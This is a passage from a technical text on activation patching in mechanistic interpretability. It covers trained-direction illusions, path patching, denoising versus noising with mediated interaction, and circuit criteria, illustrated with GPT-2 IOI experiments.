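Since there are infinitely many directions, researchers usually find one by training. In distributed alignment search (DAS), gradient descent adjusts v until patching along it gives the desired answer on a set of prompt pairs. The experimenter needs a hypothesis about which variable to look for and pairs that differ in it, and must train again for each task and site.

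A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Training needs no hypothesis about the task, and one dictionary can serve many tasks. To restore a feature, the experimenter multiplies its direction by its clean strength minus its corrupted strength, then adds the result to the corrupted activation.

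The features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but the autoencoder learns them from patterns in the activations, so a patching experiment has to test whether the model uses them. The autoencoder's reconstruction also never quite matches the original activation, so replacing the activation with it can change the output before any feature has been patched. Experimenters can avoid this by keeping the original activation and adding only the difference that patching the feature makes to the reconstruction, although anything the autoencoder fails to capture remains untested.

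### Patches that activate a dormant route

Training a direction to change the output carries a risk that patching a whole component does not. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is 0 on every normal input, and the output Y equals the second coordinate.

| What the patch restores | Resulting state | Y |
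|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (½, ½) | ½ |

The clean and corrupted states differ by (1, 0), which has a projection of length 1/√2 onto the diagonal. The patch therefore adds 1/√2 times (1, 1)/√2, or (½, ½). This changes the second coordinate, which affects Y, even though the two states differ only in the first, which has no effect on Y. The patch raises Y although this component carries none of the input's effect in a normal run.

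In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, the first coordinate is causally disconnected and the second is dormant. They found a case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. The S-inhibition heads pass the position of the repeated name to the name movers. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a direction encoding that position at the last token, both inside the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8.

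The effect of each patch was measured as the percentage by which it reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. At 100% the model no longer prefers the right name, and above 100% it prefers the repeated one.

| What they patched | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
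| Only the part of it that the next step depends on | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that the next step ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

The "next step" is the output matrix for the direction inside the MLP, and the name movers' queries for the direction in the residual stream. Inside the MLP, patching the trained direction worked far better than patching the whole activation, but removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, removing the part that the queries ignore made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that the model does use this direction. They also found a direction with a strong effect inside the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, so a successful patch may reveal little about what the MLP has learned.

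The same thing happened with factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching along trained directions inside the MLPs could switch the model's answer from one fact to another. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, and so did patching along the trained directions after removing the part that has no effect on the rest of the model.

Makelov and colleagues expect such cases to be common wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's activations vary with the message because it takes the message as input, and some direction in those activations could write a similar message back. GPT-2 small's MLPs also have at least 2,304 independent directions that don't affect their output, because each MLP maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs. The argument is informal, and they demonstrate the problem on only two tasks. They recommend searching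 for directions in the residual stream, where the information cannot bypass the patch at that token, and also testing a direction's role by other means.

### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such patches occur but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations normally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can also have an ignored part. The patches reveal facts about how the network represents information, including routes it could use. Geiger is an author of both papers.

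They use a toy network from the original paper to show that the test can reject a correct answer. Given a number x, the network computes the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron clearly carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the whole direction gives an output of 5. Patching along only the first part gives 1.8, a fifth of the way from 1 to 5.

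This result depends on leaving that part at its shortened length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the patch give 5 again. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that the original code rescales the parts and that this makes the drop larger, but in this network it removes the drop. The toy example can't settle the question either way. Without rescaling, the test rejects both the correct direction and the misleading one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, which keeps 40% of its effect. With rescaling, it accepts both, because a network with one output depends on only one direction.

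Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2, where patching the MLP direction reversed the model's choice between the two names in only 4.2% of prompts. They consider this a failure to find any structure, and mention scores around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues answer that four heads write the position signal and three others use it, so patching one component can shift the logit difference considerably without reversing the choice. That seems reasonable, and a low success rate would not explain why patching one direction had an effect of 46.7% when patching the whole activation had an effect of −8%.

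Both groups agree that the network can respond to these patched states. Much of their remaining disagreement is about which question to ask. The aim of mediation analysis is to find what carries the input's effect in ordinary runs, so it excludes a route that ordinary inputs don't activate.

### Patched states unlike natural ones

The patch can activate a dormant pathway because it creates a state that no input would produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Grant and co-workers, which showed that interventions can push a network's states outside their normal distribution and activate hidden pathways.

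An unnatural state is not always a problem, though. In the three-neuron network, the first and third neurons are always equal. Patching the third neuron's value from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5). This state never occurs naturally, but the mismatch is harmless because the output does not depend on the first neuron. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, but this patch changes it through the second neuron, which is 0 on every real input.

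Distance from natural activations is therefore, by itself, a poor reason to reject a patch. It is more useful to check whether the part that later layers depend on also varies in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues did this for the layer 8 MLP by measuring its output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. This output barely varied with the order of the names in unpatched runs, but varied much more after the patch.

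### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues' trained direction had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole state that contains it (123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz report many such cases. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate linguistic features, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole state. One possible explanation is that DAS isolates the concept better because it leaves out irrelevant or opposing information.

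They show that this doesn't follow. Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let w contain the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

(w · d)(d · Δ)

If the experimenter splits the state into orthogonal directions, the effects of those directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole state. One direction's effect can exceed that total only if the other effects add up to a negative number.

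In their example, Δ = (1, 0) is the direction of the concept and w = (1, 1). Restoring the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along Δ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching at right angles to that halfway direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than Δ because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the input never changes that coordinate. The perpendicular direction moves it back by the same amount. Δ represents the concept exactly, even though patching along it has a smaller effect than patching along the halfway direction.

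Ordinary DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it favours such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS to match the total effect of the input instead of maximising the probability of the desired answer. Across 14 models, this lowered the trained direction's effect in the last state before the output from far above the total effect to close to it. Inside the network, ordinary DAS also found effects at sites where restoring the whole state had no significant effect.

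Anyone who reports the effect of a trained direction should therefore also report the effect of the whole activation at the same site. The total effect is a less suitable reference for part of a layer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz restored the whole states at two words in Pythia-410m, they recovered about 120% of the total effect without training anything.

### Paths between components

Patching a component measures its total effect through all later paths. Suppose restoring head A has an effect of 2, and restoring a later head B also has an effect of 2. A might act entirely through B, or it might write to the output directly while B takes A's signal and adjusts it. Two toy networks with these scores show the difference. They include a third component, C, and both A and C go from 0 in the corrupted run to 1 in the clean run.

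| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2A | 3C − A |
| Output | B | 3A + B |
| Effect of restoring A | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of restoring B | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of A through B | 2 | −1 |
| Direct effect of A on the output | 0 | 3 |

In network 2, B takes away a third of what A contributes. B still gets a positive score when restored alone, because its clean value also includes the signal from C.

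Path patching produces the last two rows. To measure the effect of A through B:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted inputs and save all activations.
2. Run the corrupted input with A's output restored. Hold every other component between A and B at its corrupted value, so that A can influence B only directly. Save the output that B computes.
3. Run the corrupted input once more, with A left corrupted. Overwrite B's output with the one saved in step 2 and let everything after B compute freely.
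4. Subtract the corrupted run's metric from the result.

In network 2, step 2 gives B = −1, because A is 1 and C is still 0. Step 3 then gives an output of −1. To measure A's direct effect, the experimenter restores A and holds all later components, including B, at their corrupted values. The output is then 3.

The receiving end can also be one input of a component. An attention head computes queries, which determine what it looks for, separately from the keys and values it takes from each token. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries.

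Each path takes two extra runs, so testing all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes about 19,000 runs per prompt pair. Treating queries, keys and values separately triples that. Researchers avoid most of this work by starting at the output, finding the heads that affect it directly, and then looking only for heads that affect those. They still choose which paths to follow largely by hand. Mueller and colleagues wrote in the 2024 version of their survey that no automatic method could yet search all possible subgraphs of a network at scale.

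"Direct" can also have different meanings in different path-patching studies. Some experimenters freeze only the attention heads and let the MLPs recompute, so what they call a direct effect includes any route that passes only through MLPs.

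## Sufficient or necessary: the direction of the patch

The restored runs described so far copy clean activations into the corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether a mediator's clean value is enough to bring the behaviour back. In noising, the experimenter instead runs the model on the clean input, overwrites the mediator with its corrupted value and measures how far the metric falls.

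Causal tracing uses denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for scoring components, and *reward-lens* also uses it by default. The two directions can give very different scores. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' IOI experiment on GPT-2 small, restoring the name mover head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting the head lowered it by only 0.294.

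### Two indirect effects from four outputs

As before, a is the corrupted input and a' the clean one. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the letters the other way round.) Testing a mediator in both directions takes four outputs:

| Output | Bypass starts from | Mediator value from | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Corrupted input | Corrupted input | Corrupted run |
| Y(a, M(a')) | Corrupted input | Clean input | Denoising |
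| Y(a', M(a)) | Clean input | Corrupted input | Noising |
| Y(a') | Clean input | Clean input | Clean run |

Three of the effects below were defined earlier, where the pure effects were called simply "direct" and "indirect". The total indirect effect and the interaction are new:

- Total effect = Y(a') − Y(a)
- Pure indirect effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a), which denoising measures
- Total indirect effect = Y(a') − Y(a', M(a)), which noising measures
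- Pure direct effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a)
- Interaction = Y(a') − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a)

The interaction is the total indirect effect minus the pure one, so

total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

Adding and subtracting Y(a', M(a)) splits the total effect in two:

total effect = [Y(a') − Y(a', M(a))] + [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a)]

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the pure direct effect. Therefore

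total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

In the earlier toy model, Y = 2M + B, the interaction was zero and both directions gave 2. With an interaction term added, Y = 2M + B + 3MB, the four outputs are 0, 2, 1 and 6. Denoising now gives 2 and noising gives 5. The difference of 3 is an effect that neither the mediator nor the bypass can produce alone. Noising includes it in the mediator's effect, and denoising leaves it out.

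When the mediator is the residual stream at all tokens in one layer, no path bypasses it. Patching in either direction then gives the total effect, and the interaction is zero, which provides another check on the code.

The names of these effects vary between papers. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the pure indirect effect, because it holds the input at its reference value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same name, abbreviated to NIE, for the total indirect effect, and say in a footnote that they follow a later convention by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by writing "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect". Statisticians also call the interaction defined above the "mediated interaction", to distinguish it from the "reference interaction", which is part of the pure direct effect.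 *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for the mediated interaction.

Pearl's paper already contains the noising quantity but doesn't give it a separate name. One of its theorems states that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here from clean to corrupted. That reverse effect is Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), which is the noising score with its sign changed.

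### What "sufficient" and "necessary" mean

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of which are necessary to maintain it. A finding of sufficiency or necessity applies only to the chosen input pair and metric, with the rest of the model left as it is.

Suppose restoring one head brings back the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt is still an English sentence about people in a shop, and every later layer still processes the restored activation. The head's output is therefore sufficient only together with everything the two runs share. The logit difference may also return to its clean value while other predictions stay corrupted.

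A fall in the metric after noising shows that the behaviour gets worse when the component takes that particular corrupted value. This doesn't prove that the model needs the component's information in general, because part of the fall may come from what Li and Janson call spoofing. An activation from a prompt whose answer is "John", for example, can add evidence for "John".

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses "sufficient" and "necessary" in this restricted sense. The researchers gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 copies of the symbols B and C in varying proportions, followed by 50 copies of A. They measured how the proportion changed the logit difference between the answers "various" and "successful". Neither answer is correct, so neither kind of prompt is naturally the clean one. The researchers patched average head outputs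 from prompts with many Bs into prompts with few, and vice versa. In a separate test, they set the same heads' outputs to zero.

When the Bs came first, setting a single head to zero removed 91% of the effect of the proportion, and patching that head reproduced the effect with an average score of 0.97 out of 1. When the Cs came first, zeroing 12 heads together removed only 66% of the effect, and patching them scored 0.76. Li and colleagues point out that zeroing heads can remove an effect merely by disrupting the model, and that recovering the effect inside a full model does not prove that the heads form a sufficient subnetwork. They also report the two patching directions separately, because an average can hide a weak score in one direction. For example, scores of 1 and 0.45 would average 0.725 and pass their threshold of 0.70.

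### AND gates and OR gates

Logic gates show how much the results of the two patching directions can differ. Suppose the mediator M and the bypass B are both 0 in the corrupted run and both 1 in the clean run. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

| | M AND B | M OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a), both corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Y(a, M(a')), only the mediator clean | 0 | 1 |
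| Y(a', M(a)), only the bypass clean | 0 | 1 |
| Y(a'), both clean | 1 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect (denoising) | 0 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect (noising) | 1 | 0 |
| Pure direct effect | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |

Denoising misses the mediator in an AND gate because the path that bypasses it is still corrupted. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body, and the drug and the activated proteins then attack the disease together. Neither works without the other, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

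Noising misses the mediator in an OR gate because the bypass alone keeps the output at 1. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a standard case from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, and the same is true of Billy. Removing one cause at a time would suggest that neither rock broke the bottle. (Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on the OR gate twice says "denoising" where it means "noising".)

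A network can approximate an OR gate without implementing explicit logic. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum activation, corrupting only one of them hardly changes the third. But Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown components of a large language model to be fully redundant while all were active. Parallel contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

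In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for an IOI circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and used the differences to classify the connections. They assigned connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to what they call ADDER gates, whose inputs add up.

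They tested the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring the KL divergence of the output. With AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. With OR gates, removing one did little. With ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The AND gates typically joined heads with different roles in the known IOI circuit, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role.

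The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will contain many ADDER connections that the smaller circuit lacks, and these will look like ANDs. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore gave both circuits about the same number of connections. This makes large errors less likely, but a connection with an effect near the cutoff can still get the wrong label.

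### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuit, a head copies "Nobel" forward and a neuron combines it with "Peace" to predict "Prize". The circuit also shows what patching in each direction reveals when components work in sequence. The corrupted prompt is now random words.

| Mediator | Does denoising restore "Prize"? | Does noising remove "Prize"? |
|---|---|---|
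| Embedding of "Nobel" | No | Yes |
| Embedding of "Peace" | No | Yes |
| Output of the head | No | Yes |
| Output of the neuron | Yes | Yes |

Noising finds all four, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output gives the neuron "Nobel" but not "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" gives it "Peace" but not "Nobel". The neuron's clean output already contains the result of everything before it. An activation can therefore be sufficient because it comes late in the computation, even if most of the computation happened before it.

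A set of activations that restores the behaviour is a cross-section of the circuit. Together they carry everything the later steps need, but the set need not include the components before or after it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with paths. Restoring both the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the head then passes the right signal to the neuron by itself. If the experimenter instead corrupts every path that the behaviour can do without, three must stay clean: those two and the path from the head to the neuron. Noising therefore finds more of the circuit in this example, although restoring would find more with an OR gate.

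### One circuit, two rankings

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as the clean one, but with unrelated names in all three places. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for some of the heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
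|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
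| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 | 144 | 144 |

Almost all of the noising effect of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads is interaction. As with the S-inhibition heads, restoring their signal cannot bring back a name that the corrupted prompt lacks. In the clean run both names are present, so losing the signal hurts performance. All nine heads of these types are among the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 is also among the top 26 by denoising.

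Name movers show the opposite pattern. Restoring 9.9 inserts the name "Mary" into a run that otherwise lacks it. Corrupting 9.9 has a much smaller effect because the clean run has other sources of the name, and later heads can also respond to the change. Corrupting 9.6 in the clean run even improves the average logit difference by 0.473, so a study that used only noising could classify this name mover as harmful.

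The effects also vary a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. With 1,000 prompts the averages are precise, but they are poor predictions of the effect on any single prompt.

To compare the two directions across all heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the heads' average denoising effects and their average noising effects. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

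| Task in GPT-2 small | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, changing one word between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, swapping names | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, replacing the last two digits of the first year with 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, replacing all names | 0.509 |

Some larger models had much lower correlations, down to 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. Part of this drop may come from heads that have almost no effect. Larger models have more of these heads, and small differences can completely change their ranking without affecting the heads that matter. A correlation over only the strongest heads would be more informative about the shortlist a researcher would use.

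### Why similar inputs shrink the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on the interaction. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream, at the point where the mediator adds its output, into the final metric. Write δ_M for the change in the mediator's output between the corrupted and clean inputs, and δ_B for the change in everything else in the stream. Then

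interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which describes the function's curvature. The four outputs correspond to the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. H̄ is the average of ∇²Ψ over this parallelogram, and the maximum is taken over the same region.

The formula follows from comparing slopes. The denoising effect adds up the slope of Ψ along the mediator's change while the bypass is corrupted, and the noising effect does the same while the bypass is clean. Their difference is therefore how much moving the bypass changes the slope, which a mixed second derivative measures. If Ψ is a plane between the four corners, the slope stays the same and the interaction is zero.

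For Y = MB, the mixed second derivative is 1. If M and B both go from 0 to 1, the interaction is 1, but if both go from 0 to 0.1, it is 0.01. The interaction shrinks a hundredfold, whereas effects in a linear model would shrink tenfold, so pairs of inputs with similar activations tend to give similar results in both directions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the patched activation of six IOI heads gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, and the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when the bypass change stays fixed and the curvature varies little.

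The bound depends on the distances between activations, and changing a single word can still move some activations a long way. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't guarantee a large interaction.

Because Ψ includes the metric, the choice of metric alone can create an interaction. In the earlier example with two layers that each add 2 to the right answer's logit, the interaction is zero when measured in logits but about 23 percentage points (35.5 − 6.9 − 6.9 + 1) when measured in probability.

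The bound also matters for benchmarks. Tracr, which compiles hand-written algorithms into transformer weights, supplies test models with known circuits. It stores each variable in separate directions of the residual stream, so most effects add. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any mediator or input pair. A circuit-finding method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on the disagreement that occurs in GPT-2.

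### Symmetric pairs can hide an interaction

Similarity may only partly explain the high correlations on subject-verb agreement and IOI with swapped names. In both tasks, either prompt in a pair can serve as the clean one. This symmetry can make interactions cancel on average even when they are large on every prompt.

Suppose the right answer in an invented IOI pair is "Mary" for prompt p and "John" for prompt q. The logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is 3.5 on p and −3.5 on q. Patching a head from q into p lowers this difference to 1.5, and patching the same head from p into q raises it to −3. If q is the clean prompt instead, the metric is the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary".

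| | p is clean | q is clean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising effect | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Noising effect | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Interaction | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts turns each denoising run into a noising run. If a dataset uses every pair in both orders, the average denoising and noising effects must agree exactly, whatever the network does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues correlate averages over prompts, so a correlation near 1 on a balanced, symmetric dataset would not show that interactions are small. The average absolute size of the interaction would be a better test.

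### Reading the gap between the directions

Noising needs only one extra run per mediator, because the clean and corrupted runs already exist. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 290 runs per prompt pair instead of 146. A study should report both effects, the gap between them, and how they vary across prompts. If there is time for only one direction, denoising is better for finding where the model holds information that can restore an answer, and noising is better for finding what the behaviour currently relies on. Heimersheim and Nanda add that denoising usually detects too little and noising too much, and that a narrow difference between the prompts reduces both problems.

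A positive gap can indicate an AND gate, but it can also arise when the mediator protects the output from harm that the input causes through another route. Mueller discusses a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder is the input, ducking is the mediator and survival is the output. Without the boulder, the hiker survives whether or not they duck, so the denoising effect is 0. With the boulder, they survive only by ducking, so the noising effect is 1 and the gap (the interaction) is +1. But the total effect is 0, because the hiker survives with or without the boulder.

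The negative name mover 10.7 has a positive interaction for yet another reason. It lowers the logit difference in both directions, but less in the clean run than in the corrupted run. A negative interaction is ambiguous too, because it can come from redundancy, saturation or later components that react to the patch. For example, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have negative interactions, yet disabling all the name movers hardly changes the backup heads' effects. The sign convention also changes when researchers corrupt two components together, and an AND gate between them then gives a negative cross-interaction.

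Mueller recommends counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. This rule finds the inputs of simple AND and OR gates, but it can fail when the gates combine. Suppose the output is (M OR B₁) AND B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are parts of the bypass. Restoring M alone doesn't change the output because B₂ is still corrupted, and corrupting M alone doesn't change it because B₁ is still clean. Both effects and the interaction are zero, although M can contribute to the answer. Detecting that contribution requires patching M together with B₁ or B₂.

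### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report and use the interaction instead of trying to remove it. In IOI, its size and sign help separate heads with different roles, and a large value indicates that a ranking based on one patching direction may miss part of the mechanism. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that such effects can correspond to real processes.

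Ikram and VanderWeele give the example of acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, so the inflammation causes cancer only while the reflux continues, which is pure interaction. Radiation damage to the reproductive organs, by contrast, can cause infertility long after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor would want to know which applies, because stopping the exposure would prevent the disease only in the first case.

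The evidence for using interaction this way in neural networks is still narrow. Wang and colleagues had already identified the IOI heads' roles, so the 2026 study shows that interaction values often agree with known roles, not that they can reveal unknown ones. Even in this circuit the match is imperfect. Of the eight backup name movers, five have a negative interaction, one has a clearly positive one, and two are close to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is unusually modular and that the values would be harder to interpret where functions are spread across many components.

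The value also depends on the prompts, so it is not a fixed property of a head. When the names are swapped instead of replaced with unrelated ones, the average interactions in IOI largely disappear, and none of the four induction heads still ranks in the top 26 under noising. Changing the metric can also alter the interaction.

The paper also overstates the problem when it says that interaction has been present in every activation patching study. Its own derivation shows that denoising measures the pure indirect effect, so Meng and colleagues' restored runs do not include this interaction. A researcher who wants to know what the clean run relies on should count losses that depend on other components, so a noising score should not be treated as a faulty estimate of the pure effect. The interaction is most useful as a prompt for further tests, because it combines a head's relations with everything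 in the bypass into one number, and only experiments that also patch other components can show which are responsible.

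## Several components at once

A ranked list gives the effect of patching each component while all the others run normally. The effect of patching several together can be quite different from the sum of their separate effects. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early MLPs with their averages over corrupted prompts. Replacing MLP 1's output lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and replacing MLP 2's lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. The gap between the joint effect and the sum was far larger for the neurons in Vig and colleagues' study, though their metric may explain much of it.

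To identify a circuit from a list of components, researchers choose a set of them, corrupt everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is knocked out, and M \ K is the model with the set K knocked out.

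| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | \|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)\| is small for every subset K of the circuit |
| Minimality | For every component v in C, there is a set K of other circuit components for which \|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)\| is large |

Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either works. C₁ alone is faithful, because the model still answers correctly without C₂. It is not complete, because knocking out C₁ removes the whole proposed circuit, while the full model still answers correctly using C₂. The union of the two is complete. It also passes the minimality test, although removing a part of C₁ does no damage while C₂ is intact. The test allows the experimenter to knock out C₂ first, and removing any part of C₁ then harms performance.

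Removing components one at a time can also make a circuit look as small as possible when a smaller one would work. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The circuit has three components with the values x₂, x₁ and x₁, and its output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves the output unchanged.

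To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammatical information but removes the names and the information that one of them is repeated. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information about repetition, because all of those sentences repeat a name.

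### How Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit

The search worked backwards from the output, using path patching to corrupt one path at a time in the clean run. Each head with a large effect on a receiver (the output or a head already found) was added to the circuit and used as a receiver in the next step.

| Receiver | Heads found | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the last token | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover |
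| Output at the last token | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name mover |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | Less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token |

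Path patching shows that a head matters to a receiver but not what the head does, so "Interpretability in the Wild" used separate tests to find that out. For the name movers, it calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, they patched in outputs from sentences with other names, with the names in other places, or both. The results fitted a simple sum:

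logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. The heads therefore mainly signal to the name movers which position to avoid, and to a lesser degree which name.

These steps produced 18 heads. To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in the damaged model and found other heads now writing the answer. They named the eight strongest that did not belong to another group the backup name movers, using a cutoff of a 2% effect, which they called arbitrary. Four of the eight behave like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

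The 26 heads together passed some of the tests better than others:

- The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.
- Knocking out random subsets or whole types of head gave small incompleteness scores. A search for the worst subset found one with a score of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.
- Every head had a minimality score of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

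A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. A faithfulness score can therefore improve when a researcher leaves out components that work against the behaviour. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues knocked out random subsets or whole types of head, but the two circuits did about equally badly when the researchers searched for the worst subset.

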